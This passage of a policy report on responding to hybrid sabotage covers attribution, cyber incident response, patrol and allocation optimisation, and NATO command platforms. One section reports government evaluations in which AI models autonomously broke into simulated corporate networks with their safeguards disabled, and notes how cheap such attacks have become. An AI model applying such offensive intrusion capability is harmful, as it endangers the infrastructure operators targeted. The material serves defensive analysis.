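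Linking two attacks to each other is a much smaller claim than attributing them to a government, and the German grid attacks of September 2026 show the danger of confusing these claims. The two attacks took place on the same day and were plausibly connected. But a program that matched incidents by country, date and type of target could easily have grouped them with the drone at Leipzig/Halle Airport, which Germany blamed on Russia, and so attributed the grid attacks to Russia too. The federal prosecutor made no such attribution.

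### Attaching a confidence level

Analysts should therefore break attribution into separate judgements. Suppose they estimate a 90% chance that two fires were deliberate. If the fires were deliberate, they estimate a 70% chance that the same group set both, and if the same group did, a 50% chance that a foreign state ordered them. The probability that all three are true is the product, about 32%. A summary reading "probable state-backed arson campaign" would be wrong, even though each step is at least as likely as not.

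The commander needs to know the quality of the evidence behind a probability as well as the figure itself. An estimate of 50% may rest on good but conflicting evidence or on almost no evidence, and another day of investigation is likely to change it much only in the second case. The entry on the common operating picture should therefore give the judgement, its probability, the quality of the evidence, the time and the analyst's name, and link to the original reports. Without these links, a police suspicion can enter the military picture, reappear in an intelligence summary and return to the police as apparent confirmation. The links let software count that suspicion once and, if the police drop it, warn everyone who relied on it.

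*Not Yet War, but Peace Long Gone* (PRIF Blog, 2026), from a German peace research institute, argues that Europe cannot wait for certainty. This is persuasive for protective measures, because a guard at a substation is useful whether or not the next attacker works for Russia. Poland deployed 10,000 troops to protect infrastructure after the railway sabotage of November 2025. Retaliation needs much firmer evidence, and attribution also has legal consequences.

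### From a cyber alert to a military team

Unlike a fire, a cyber incident leaves logs that software can act on directly. Suppose an intruder enters a power company's network. The response would usually have four steps, though details vary by company and country.

1. Monitoring software raises an alert. An engineer's account has logged in at 3 am from an unfamiliar country and is copying passwords. The software may suspend the account or isolate a laptop within seconds, without asking anyone, because a mistake costs the engineer perhaps an hour of work.
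2. Analysts carry out triage, which means sorting alerts by urgency. Software groups and ranks the alerts, and an analyst checks what the intruder can reach. Access to office email is serious, but access to the circuit breakers is an emergency.
3. The company contains the intrusion by disconnecting machines and changing passwords. A manager who understands the grid should approve the larger steps, since disconnecting the control system could itself cause a blackout. A hasty move can also alert an intruder who has a second way in.
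4. If the company cannot cope, it calls in contractors and the national cyber agency. If they lack the people, the government may ask the armed forces for a team.

Such a team can bring specialists in hunting for hidden intruders, along with secret intelligence on how a hostile state's hackers work. It does not know the company's network, so it needs to work with the company's engineers. The request should state which systems are affected, what the team may access or change, and for how long. Sending the team also leaves fewer people to defend the military's own networks, so automated triage helps a commander mainly by keeping routine cases away from the team.

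AI may help here as well. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describe how they are testing the most capable models in government cyber defence. They note that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real ones. The same limit applies to tests of attackers.

### How cheap AI attacks have become

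The most striking of those tests date from December 2026 and used the hardest simulated company network built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

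Progress has been quick. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, and it did so only in April. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

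The conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In a real company, staff who noticed the intrusion in the first hour or two could have cut it off. A second evaluator, the company Irregular, tests models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the hard challenges.

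The missing safeguards may matter less against a hostile state, because it can download an open-weight model and remove the safeguards itself. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models in the AI Security Institute's own tests, and the gap later narrowed. The institute cautions that this trend does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

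For a military headquarters, the number of attempts may matter more than their speed. At $168 each, 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000. No country has 100 spare military cyber teams, so companies would have to stop most of the attacks themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

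### How attackers use AI

Hybrid CoE's *Artificial intelligence in hybrid threat operations* (October 2026), by Tinna Þuríður Sigurðardóttir and Martin Cvetko, divides attackers' use of AI into three clusters: "probe and exploit" (penetrating digital systems), "generate and amplify" (shaping what a society believes), and "sense and target" (directing the attackers' own effort). Sigurðardóttir and Cvetko conclude that AI changes the structure of existing threats as well as adding new tools.

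The network tests support this for cyber intrusion, where a small budget is now enough for work that once needed a skilled team. The change looks more gradual in propaganda. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* finds that Chinese state-linked actors use AI for tailored content and large-scale monitoring, while Russia uses widely available tools to amplify established tactics.

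The evidence is thinnest for directing sabotage on land. RUSI's *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, a commentary from October 2026, argues that AI agents could make Russia's networks of disposable saboteurs cheaper and more persistent. This is plausible because recruiters have to find candidates on Telegram or TikTok, win their trust and gradually give them more serious tasks, and a language model could hold hundreds of these conversations at once. But the recruiters in ICCT's cases managed with chat apps and payments of often only a few hundred euros.

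### False reports and staged incidents

An attacker can also spread false information before a commander has chosen which forces to send. Callers with cloned voices might report smoke at three substations, or someone might post a fabricated video of a burning railway depot. Officials cited in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) expect AI to make the information environment even less transparent.

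Checking whether AI made the video is not enough, because a genuine video of last year's fire is just as misleading. Ali Fisher, a speaker at an event summarised by the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, warned against "AI tunnel vision" and urged more attention to how information spreads. The watch officer mainly needs to know whether the depot is burning, and a call to the depot or a passing patrol can settle that in minutes.

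As with ship tracks, cross-checks add little when they share a source. Ten posts may all come from one video, and an intruder in a grid operator's network may falsify the readings that the staff use to verify a report. It helps to ask someone who is physically there. But a patrol cannot expose a decoy, because a staged incident really happens. The device is real, and both the bomb disposal team and the sensor data confirm it. The staff are wrong about its purpose, which becomes a problem of allocation.

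Deception about who is responsible can last longest because even the perpetrator may believe it. ICCT describes Russian-backed Telegram channels that posed as British right-wing extremists and offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. In another case, after an arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the targeted house. Anyone who took up such an offer could honestly confess to a racist attack and still mislead the police about who organised it. The police could correct that error only with evidence from the payments or the handlers' communications.

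### Combining data from different services

Different organisations usually hold the evidence in such a case. The police have the suspect's phone, a bank has the payment records, an intelligence service may know who the handler is, and a company has the camera footage. Each has reasons not to share. Detectives worry about spoiling a trial, intelligence officers about exposing a source, and companies about customers, competitors and liability. Privacy law may also forbid using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Even when everyone agrees to share, their systems may be incompatible. The same Ukrainian name can appear in three spellings, and a secret network may have no connection to an unclassified one.

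Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre addresses part of this problem. It is a partnership between the civilian technology ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. According to DSIT and the NCSC, the centre leads work on applying advanced AI to cyber defence across government. A shared picture of sabotage would be a larger undertaking because it would also need police files, military reports and private companies' records.

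Services can sometimes cooperate without merging their databases. In October 2025 Romanian and Polish authorities jointly foiled a plot to send incendiary parcels through a Ukrainian courier company. A modest technical step would be to let a military analyst ask whether a phone number appears in police files and receive only a yes or no, with the name of an officer to call. The police would keep control of the evidence, and the analyst would learn that two incidents may be connected. However, the analyst would have to think of asking about that number, and searching all the files for unknown links would still require much wider access.

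## Calculating which forces to send and which to hold back

Once the staff have judged how likely each incident is to be hostile, someone has to divide a limited number of units among the incidents. An experienced operations officer can do this without a computer when there are three incidents. With a dozen incidents and thirty units, there are more combinations than anyone can compare, but optimisation software can search them for the best one. Supplying the inputs is harder than running the search, because officers must put numbers on things they normally discuss in words, and the quality of the answer depends on those numbers.

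### The assignment problem

Mathematicians call the simplest version the assignment problem. For every incident i and every unit j, the software chooses x(i,j), which is 1 if unit j goes to incident i and 0 if it does not. It looks for the choice that maximises this sum over all pairs:

Σ p(i) × v(i) × e(i,j) × x(i,j)

Here p(i) is the probability that incident i is a hostile act, v(i) is the loss at stake, and e(i,j) is the chance that unit j prevents the loss if sent. Each incident gets at most one unit, and each unit goes to at most one incident. The staff can also forbid a pairing, for instance because the unit has no legal power to act there.

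Suppose a ship has slowed over a cable, someone has found a device on a rail bridge, and a port's computer network is failing. The headquarters can call on a patrol ship, a helicopter, an infantry platoon and a cyber team. The table uses invented numbers. Each cell gives e and then the score, p × v × e. Every other pairing scores zero.

| Incident | p | v | Patrol ship | Helicopter | Platoon | Cyber team |
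|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship over a cable | 0.3 | 100 | 0.5, scores 15 | 0.8, scores 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Rail bridge | 0.6 | 40 | 0 | 0.6, scores 14.4 | 0.5, scores 12 | 0 |
| Port network | 0.8 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7, scores 28 |

The best plan sends the helicopter to the ship, the platoon to the bridge and the cyber team to the port, and scores 24 + 12 + 28 = 64. The patrol ship stays in harbour. The helicopter goes to the ship, even though that incident is the least likely to be hostile, because the cable is worth much more than the bridge.

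Now suppose the legal adviser says that the helicopter may not be used against the ship. The best remaining plan sends the patrol ship to the cable and the helicopter to the bridge, and scores 57.4. The prohibition changes the orders of three units, including the platoon, which now has no task.

A doubtful alert can have the same effect. Moving the helicopter from the ship to the bridge adds 2.4 there compared with using the platoon. The less effective patrol ship then takes over at the cable, for a loss of 30 × p. The move is therefore worthwhile once p for the ship falls below 0.08. In the earlier example of ship detection, a ship that had failed two independent checks had about an 8% chance of being hostile, which is almost exactly this threshold.

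### How a solver finds the best plan

This example has only 16 possible plans, including those that leave units idle. With 20 incidents and 20 units that can each go anywhere, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair them all, too many for the software to list.

One standard method starts from any workable plan and looks for a chain of swaps that raises the total score. In the plan that scores 57.4, replacing the patrol ship with the helicopter at the cable gains 9, and replacing the helicopter with the platoon at the bridge loses 2.4. Together the swaps add 6.6, which brings the score to 64. When no chain raises the total, the plan is provably the best. The amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, and a laptop can handle several hundred units in about a second.

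An officer who assigns the highest-scoring pairing first, then the next highest, would also reach 64. This shortcut can miss the best plan, however. If the patrol ship's chance of protecting the cable were 0.75, the helicopter would still be the better unit for the cable, but the best plan would send the helicopter to the bridge and the patrol ship to the cable, scoring 64.9.

Travel time, fuel and crew rest can rule out a pairing or lower its e. A helicopter with three hours of fuel cannot search for two hours at a site 40 minutes away, because the whole trip takes three hours and 20 minutes. A crew that must start its rest at six cannot take a task that ends at eight. Delays lower e because a unit that arrives late prevents less. In the example, the helicopter should go to the ship only while its chance of success there is above 0.58. If every ten minutes of delay lowered that chance by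 0.1, after a delay of 22 minutes it should go to the bridge instead.

### Several units at one incident

The rule of one unit per incident keeps the arithmetic simple, but a real commander might well send both the helicopter and the patrol ship to the cable. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the pair scores 27. The patrol ship would score 15 alone but adds only 3 to the helicopter's 24. The best plan is much harder to find when the scores of units sent to the same incident can't simply be added.

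Air defence planners have studied this version for decades as the weapon-target assignment problem. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as minimising the total expected value of the surviving targets, which is the sum of each target's value multiplied by the chance that every weapon assigned to it misses. Solving the problem directly for 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes, which is too long when missiles are on their way. Newer methods treat each group of weapons that could engage one target as a package. They start with a few packages and add another only when a calculation shows that it could improve the plan, which lets them solve problems with more than 10,000 targets and weapons.

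Pytlak and colleagues also tested software that plans for all the remaining periods, carries out only the first part of the plan, observes which targets are left and then plans again. In simulations with 400 weapons, 400 targets and three periods, this roughly halved the value of the surviving targets compared with using every weapon at once, and took less than four seconds to compute. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, it made almost no difference because every weapon had a worthwhile target from the start. A headquarters with too few units for its incidents resembles the second case, although a patrol vessel, unlike an interceptor missile, can take another task when it returns.

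No new targets appeared after the first period in these simulations. The model also requires the defender to use every weapon by the end, and Pytlak and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each one used. Without a change like this, neither their model nor the simple assignment problem gives a commander a reason to hold back a useful unit.

### What a reserve is worth

To find out what a reserve costs, the staff can run the calculation again without the unit in question.

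| Unit held back | Best score with the others | Cost of holding it |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol ship | 64 | 0 |
| Platoon | 57.4 | 6.6 |
| Helicopter | 55 | 9 |
| Cyber team | 36 | 28 |

Holding the patrol ship in reserve does not lower the plan's score, but the ship is useless inland. The helicopter can go almost anywhere, but holding it back lowers the score by 9 because the patrol ship would do the helicopter's job at the cable less well.

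Suppose there is a 20% chance of a later incident in which the helicopter would save 60. Holding it back is then worth 0.2 × 60 = 12 on average, which is more than the 9 gained by sending it now, so the commander should hold it back. The expected total is 55 + 12 = 67, compared with 64 for sending it now. The two choices have the same expected total when the chance of the later incident is 15%.

The 60 must include only the loss that the helicopter would prevent beyond what the other free units could. The calculation also assumes that the helicopter, once sent, cannot reach the later incident in time. If it could break off and get there in half the cases, the expected loss from sending it would be only 6, and the commander should send it. A unit that the commander can easily recall is therefore still partly a reserve while it is working.

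Planning under uncertainty extends this comparison to many possible futures. The staff list what might happen in the next few hours and give each scenario a probability. For each possible plan, the software works out the best response to each scenario with the units that plan would leave free. It then chooses the plan with the highest sum of its immediate score and its average later score, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities.

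Calculating which forces to send and which to hold back becomes difficult when the plan covers many periods, because each decision affects the later ones. An exact solution has to consider every state the force could be in. If each of 20 targets may or may not survive, there are about a million combinations, and with 100 targets there are more than a billion billion billion. Researchers therefore estimate the value of future states from simulations. Pytlak and colleagues describe one earlier method of this kind, in which the defender also decides how many weapons to save for future attacks. It took several hours to solve problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets. They consider finding an effective method for the version with random events an open problem.

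The most relevant evidence comes from medical evacuation. *Digital Simulations to Enhance Military Medical Evacuation Decision-Making* (Al-Husseini, 2025) describes the choice between evacuating a patient quickly and keeping the area covered as a basic trade-off that regularly challenges officers in training. The usual practice is to send the closest available helicopter, but if it goes to collect a lightly wounded soldier, it may be away when someone nearby has a life-threatening wound.

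*Approximate Dynamic Programming for the Aeromedical Evacuation Dispatching Problem* (Robbins) compared this practice with a policy that takes later calls into account, which did better by 9.6%, 9.2% and 12.4% in modelled areas with 6, 12 and 34 zones. The gain was only 2.18% in the notional Azerbaijan scenario that *Analyzing the Impact of Triage Classification Errors* (Graves, Jenkins and Robbins, 2021) used to study the effects of medics misjudging how urgent a case is. For civilian ambulances, *Operation of an ambulance fleet under uncertainty* (2022) cites a proof that sending the closest free ambulance is not the best policy when calls differ in priority.

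These gains come from models in which the planner knows how often calls arrive, and nobody has comparable statistics for sabotage. A saboteur might also wait until forces have been sent elsewhere before attacking, whereas the timing of patients' injuries doesn't depend on whether a helicopter is available.

### An opponent who watches the patrols

If an opponent is watching, the 20% chance of a later incident may rise as soon as the helicopter takes off. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that in such situations the value of an allocation depends on where the attacker strikes, which depends on what the attacker expects the defender to do. One of their examples is a coast guard positioning its vessels against traffickers.

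Suppose a commander has two sites, worth 10 and 6, and a single patrol that stops any attack on the site where it is. If the patrol always guards the more valuable site, the opponent attacks the other and the loss is 6. If it guards each site half the time, the opponent attacks the first and the expected loss is 5. The best division makes the two sites equally attractive to the opponent. If q is the share of time the patrol spends at the first site, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − q) from an attack on the first site and 6 × q from an attack on the second. These are equal when q is 62.5%, which gives an expected loss of 3.75 at either site.

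The schedule must also be random. A patrol that spends five days at the first site and then three at the second divides its time correctly, but an opponent who learns the schedule can attack the first site on day six and cause the full loss of 10. If the staff instead draw lots each morning with the same odds, an opponent who has worked out the 62.5% still won't know where the patrol will be the next day.

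Researchers call this kind of model a security game. The defender commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker observes them before picking the best target. The full version gives each target four values: what the defender and the attacker each gain or lose if the attack succeeds, and if it fails. This allows for an attacker whose priorities differ from the defender's. For example, a foreign state might prefer a spectacular fire at a shopping centre to an expensive but invisible fault in a cable.

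### How the US Coast Guard scheduled patrols in Boston

The best-documented maritime use of a security game began in April 2011, when the US Coast Guard started scheduling patrol boats in the port of Boston with software called PROTECT. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012), co-written by the software's developers and Coast Guard staff, describes how it worked.

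1. A contracted company of risk analysts gave every target in the port a value, based on economic damage, injuries and deaths.
2. The developers grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. They had first tried to plan a boat's route from target to target, but this required travel times for hundreds of pairs, and it looked like micromanagement of the crews.
3. The software generated the patrols that a boat could complete within a time limit, starting and ending at its base. At each area the crew could carry out a short activity or a longer one with a better chance of catching an attacker.
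4. It calculated how often to use each patrol, then drew the actual schedule and the starting times at random.

The developers assumed that attackers make mistakes, so in their model a better target is more likely, but not certain, to be attacked. A number called λ (lambda) sets how strongly the attacker prefers better targets. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses blindly, and at high values the attacker always picks the best target. After Coast Guard experts ruled out both extremes, the developers settled on 1.5, which makes a target that is better by one point about 4.5 times as likely to be attacked. They acknowledged that choosing the number remained a complex issue.

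The Coast Guard evaluated PROTECT by comparing patrols in Boston before and after its introduction. Earlier patrols had followed a weekly pattern, with a peak on one day and very few boats on another, and crews had not consistently visited the more valuable targets more often. Both problems disappeared after PROTECT was introduced. A team of Coast Guard staff playing attackers linked to al-Qaeda judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illicit activity, although the port had no additional boats and no earlier reports had been documented.

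The change in the patrol pattern is solid evidence that the software did what its designers intended, but the evidence that it improved security is weaker. Shieh and colleagues report no comparison with a port that kept its old schedule. The crews also received better guidance on how to patrol during the same period, which could alone explain the extra reports. The mock attackers gave an opinion about deterrence, but no real attack tested it. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) acknowledges that the evaluation of such systems "could be quite limited", and describes a controlled field experiment only for a later system on the Los Angeles Metro.

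According to its own undated summary, the US Coast Guard planned to extend PROTECT from Boston to New York and Los Angeles and then to the whole service. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) mentions the system's use to protect ferries in New York, Boston and Houston. Neither source establishes that the Coast Guard still schedules patrols this way in 2026.

Any headquarters that wants to try randomisation should expect some users to mistake a random schedule for a faulty one. The boats kept returning to one area because it was worth about ten times as much as the areas they rarely visited, but one user suspected that the schedule wasn't random. Another complained that no patrol in a 60-day test had started at 4 am or 4 pm, although 60 random draws from 24 hours will miss about two of the hours on average. Officers who fill such gaps by hand put a pattern back into the schedule.

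### Decoys, feints and attacks in several places

Suppose the ship over the cable may be a decoy, meant to draw the helicopter away. The opponent either attacks this cable, where the helicopter would save 30 more than the patrol ship, or stages the incident and attacks elsewhere, where the helicopter would save 60. If the helicopter always goes to the first incident, the opponent uses the decoy and the loss is 60. If it never goes, the opponent attacks the cable and the loss is 30. By the same arithmetic as for the two guarded sites, the helicopter should go one time in three, which makes the expected loss 20 whatever the opponent does.

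Few commanders would want to tell a parliamentary inquiry that they held back a helicopter during an incident because of a random number. Randomising routine patrols is much easier to defend because no incident is under way when the choice is made. For live incidents, a commander can get some of the benefit of randomising by varying the response and keeping the size of the reserve secret.

A feint is a related problem. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who moves towards one of two sites. The defender can see the movement but does not know the destination, and at every step permanently commits resources to one site or the other. The defender's best rule is based on the site that was the likelier target at the start. The probability of backing that site equals the share of the latest movement that brought the attacker closer to it than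 ever before, so retracing earlier movement does not count. If a ship sails four kilometres and ends up three kilometres closer to the likelier cable than at any earlier point, the defender backs that cable with a probability of 75% and the other with 25%.

In one simulated example, this rule put an average of 11.4 units of resources at the true target, compared with 11 for a defender who guessed the destination from the attacker's path and always favored the likelier target. The improvement is small, and the model has only two possible targets and an attacker who is always visible. It may suit a suspicious ship near two cables, but not an arsonist in a hired van who can travel unnoticed and choose from many targets.

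Deception can also help the defender. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who divides resources between a true asset and several decoys to mislead an attacker. The method uses decoys only when they improve the defender's result, which is sensible because guards posted at a decoy are unavailable elsewhere. It also helps only if the attacker does not already know which asset is real. An attacker can easily find a large substation but might not know where a spare transformer is stored.

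Simultaneous attacks are harder to model because the defender can move units between them. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) divides a city into neighbourhoods, works out the best play for one defending drone against one attacker in each, and then assigns the defending drones to neighbourhoods at random, with calculated probabilities. The defender may redeploy after each strike. In simulated attacks on maps of 80 real cities, this method did better than simpler rules based on earlier research. It also covers coordinated attackers who travel by road, a case close to a sabotage campaign. However, the defender in the model knows from the start how many attackers there are and how far each can travel, and learns an attacker's position after its first strike, whereas a police force would know none of this after the first explosion at a substation.

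Other recent models cover different parts of the problem. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026) models a single patroller who guards several distant sites against an attacker. The attacker chooses the site where the patroller will take longest to find him, and does harm there until he is found. Because the harm continues until then, the model fits a hidden listening device better than a bomb. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) models a defender with several kinds of resource who faces several kinds of attack, such as a headquarters with both guards and cyber teams.

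The gains in such papers can be large. In a randomly generated example in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), optimised protection reduced the expected loss by about 80% compared with spreading the same protection evenly. But this is one example with made-up values, and an even spread is a weak comparison because an officer who gave more protection to the important sites would already get part of the benefit.

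### Who decides what a site is worth

All these calculations depend on v, which no sensor can measure. The value of a cable includes money, the number of people who would lose power or internet access, and perhaps the political effect of another successful attack. Weighing these against the risk of deaths on a rail bridge is a political judgement, and a programmer or junior analyst who enters the numbers makes it for everyone.

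A scoring formula can obscure a choice about how much more to value sites that serve more people. *GUARD* (2025), a toolkit for building realistic security games, scores a site as W × (log(P + 1))^α, where P is the number of people assigned to it. The user chooses the weight W for each type of site and the exponent α, and the data don't determine which α is right. With α = 1, a site that serves 100,000 people scores only about 1.7 times as much as a site of the same type that serves 1,000. With α = 3, it scores about 4.6 times as much.

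In Boston, outside risk analysts proposed the values and the Coast Guard set the final ones. A similar division would make sense for hybrid threats, with a civilian ministry making the final decision because most of the sites belong to civilians. Owners should supply facts such as repair times, but they have an interest in exaggerating how important their sites are. The ministry should set the values before a crisis, when there is time to argue about them.

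Some values must still change during a crisis. If one of two power cables between two countries fails, the other immediately becomes more valuable. A fixed list would not reflect this, so somebody needs the authority to update it, and the system should record who changed what and when.

The formula also leaves out accidental damage, such as that from a dragged anchor, because it multiplies the loss by p, the probability of hostile action. When deciding whether to send a patrol vessel, the staff should probably replace p with the probability of damage from any cause.

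### How sensitive the answer is

An error in the inputs may have no effect on the advice or may reverse it. The thresholds below mark where the advice reverses in the worked case when one input changes at a time.

| Input | Value used | If there is no reserve, send the helicopter to the bridge instead when this is | With the later incident in mind, send the helicopter to the ship when this is |
|---|---|---|---|
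| Probability that the ship is hostile | 0.3 | below 0.08 | above 0.4 |
| Loss if the cable breaks | 100 | below about 27 | above about 133 |
| Helicopter's chance of success at the ship | 0.8 | below 0.58 | above 0.9 |
| Chance of the later incident | 0.2 | no effect | below 0.15 |
| Loss the helicopter would then prevent | 60 | no effect | below 45 |

The staff could overestimate the value of the cable by a factor of three and still choose correctly between sending the helicopter to the ship and sending it to the bridge. The decision to hold the helicopter back is sensitive to small errors, because it would change if the chance of a later incident were 14% instead of 20%, and nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely.

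Random patrols are less sensitive to errors in the sites' values. If the first of the two guarded sites is worth 12 rather than 10, the best share of time there rises from 62.5% to about 67%. A patrol that kept to the old share would have an expected loss of 4.5 instead of 4. Mutzari and colleagues similarly found in their city simulations that small changes to the values led to proportional changes in the defender's result.

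A headquarters should therefore see more than the recommended plan and its score of 64, which looks precise but has no natural unit. A more useful display would show the best plan next to the runner-up, which scores 57.4 here, and the assumption that would reverse their order. It would list the units that the plan leaves free and show how much the score would fall if each of the others were held back. It would give the reason for every forbidden pairing, so that an officer can notice when a restriction has expired. It would also show p, v and e separately, so that two officers who disagree about sending the helicopter can find out whether they disagree about the ship's intentions, the value of the cable or the weather.

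### What NATO has in service

NATO's documented tools solve simpler parts of this problem. Software can't assign units without a list of them, and compiling one is hard when the ships belong to many navies. According to the NATO Innovation Hub, the alliance had no software that automatically received messages about where ships would be and what support they would provide, and displayed this information on a map and a timeline. The NATO Maritime Availability Database (NMAD) now does this. It stores nations' messages in a standard format, and staff can correct the entries.

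NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (2026) describes NMAD as fully operational at Allied Maritime Command and accessible to ships and member nations. Neither account mentions a function that recommends which ship to send. In the assignment problem, NMAD supplies the list of units j and some of the limits on their use, and officers still work out the pairings. It covers only maritime units, so a planner would need other sources for the platoon, the cyber team and the police.

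The second tool, DINO SAAR, does calculate a plan. It automatically matches tanker aircraft to the aircraft that need fuel in flight, and updates the missions with live data while they are under way. NATO tested it in two exercises in 2025, and by March 2026 the alliance and its members were using it. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that DINO SAAR's plans needed fewer tankers for the same set of missions, but does not say how many fewer, or whether the comparison was with human planners or older software. The older software may already have been good. NATO bought a planner called JIGSAW in late 2020, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *JIGSAW Air-to-Air Refuelling Tool Proves Worth During Ramstein Ambition 21* (2021) credited it with significantly reducing the time and staff that planning required.

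Refuelling suits optimisation unusually well. Planners know which aircraft need fuel, how much and roughly when, and pilots cooperate with the plan. Everyone can agree that flying the same missions with fewer tankers is an improvement, and any tanker left free can serve as a reserve. In a sabotage campaign, by contrast, the opponent would try to make the staff's estimates of demand wrong.

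## Command platforms and language models that draft options

NATO's refuelling planner solves one kind of problem using data in a fixed format. An officer facing several suspected acts of sabotage has many different questions and would rather ask them in ordinary language. Command platforms combine a headquarters' data, and the newer ones include a language model that answers such questions and drafts courses of action.

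### One request, from question to orders

At the headquarters dealing with a ship over a cable, a device on a rail bridge and a failing port network, the duty officer types, "Which units can inspect the ship before dark, and what would that leave uncovered?" A modern platform would process this question in roughly seven steps, and errors can occur at each one.

1. The platform has already joined the data. It converts ship tracks, duty rosters, fault reports and police messages into linked records of ships, units and places, and shows them on the common operating picture. If two services use different call signs for one helicopter, the map may show two. Yesterday's roster puts a crew on duty that has gone home.
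2. A language model turns the question into searches. It has to settle when "dark" begins, and whether a unit that "can" inspect the ship must be free or merely near enough. A wrong reading produces a good answer to a question that nobody asked.
3. The platform retrieves matching records and passes them to the model. Suppose the legal adviser has forbidden using the helicopter against the ship, but filed the note under the ship's former name. The search misses it, and the draft looks exactly as it would if there were no such note.
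4. The model drafts courses of action, such as sending the helicopter, sending the patrol ship or asking the border guard for an aircraft. It may invent a flying time or offer three versions of the same plan. Because the officer asked which units can go, it may also leave out the option of holding them all back.
5. Other software compares the options. An optimiser scores them as in the assignment problem, or a simulation plays each one against a modelled opponent. Either way, the ranking depends on guesses that the officer may not see.
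6. The commander approves, changes or rejects a draft, and may accept a bad one because it came from a machine.
7. The platform writes the orders and sends them. An order can go to a unit that has taken on another task since the approval, or reach a police dispatch system that cannot read it.

The incident is imaginary, but vendors and the Pentagon have shown most of these steps in public. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes demonstrations of the American version of Maven. A user picks a target that an image-recognition model has found, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one interface. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks a language model about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and sets one in motion. The video showed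 functions that Palantir was still planning at the time.

Errors from the early steps are the hardest to notice, because every later step builds on them. According to CSIS, the Maven system at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. If each source were current 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 179 would be current only about 17% of the time, and on average about two would be stale. So an officer needs to see how old each record behind a draft is and which sources the platform could not reach.

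There is particular reason to doubt the comparison in the fifth step. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite research that found few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have been adequately validated. A simulation can calculate a helicopter's flying time correctly, but it cannot be relied on to predict whether a saboteur will strike again tonight, and more data may not help much. Probasco and colleagues also worry about assistants that do everything from identifying units to sending commands, because a chat window doesn't show the user which tasks have been tested.

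### NATO's Maven Smart System

NATO finalised the purchase of its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. The system reached what NATO (2026) calls "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, meaning it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations. NATO's security board also cleared it for the classified network, so staff may use it in real missions as well as exercises. NATO was still extending it to subordinate headquarters.

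These milestones concern delivery and permission, and a system can pass both without improving decisions. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, cites the American colonel who runs the project as saying that more than 50 applications were built into the system and deployed in 2025, and that NATO keeps the data on its own servers. The platform can work with various language models, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta.

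The best-documented use is the exercise Steadfast Deterrence, which ended in May 2026. The German general in charge of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which runs such exercises, said that his staff had tested Maven for "automated scripting and opposition forces responses", meaning that the software helped to write the events of the exercise and the simulated enemy's reactions. This is useful for trainers, but it is different from advising a commander. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that headquarters also use Maven in exercises to improve their situational awareness and speed up decisions, and that some 550 people work with it at the centre. Neither account gives results, such as how long decisions took with and without the system.

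Maven's documented role at NATO is therefore mainly to connect command systems and maintain a shared picture. The American version also ranks the units that could carry out a strike, but NATO's announcement does not mention this function. It does not mention a hybrid incident either, but this is weak evidence that Maven has not been used in one, since NATO would probably classify such a use.

### Thunderforge and other projects

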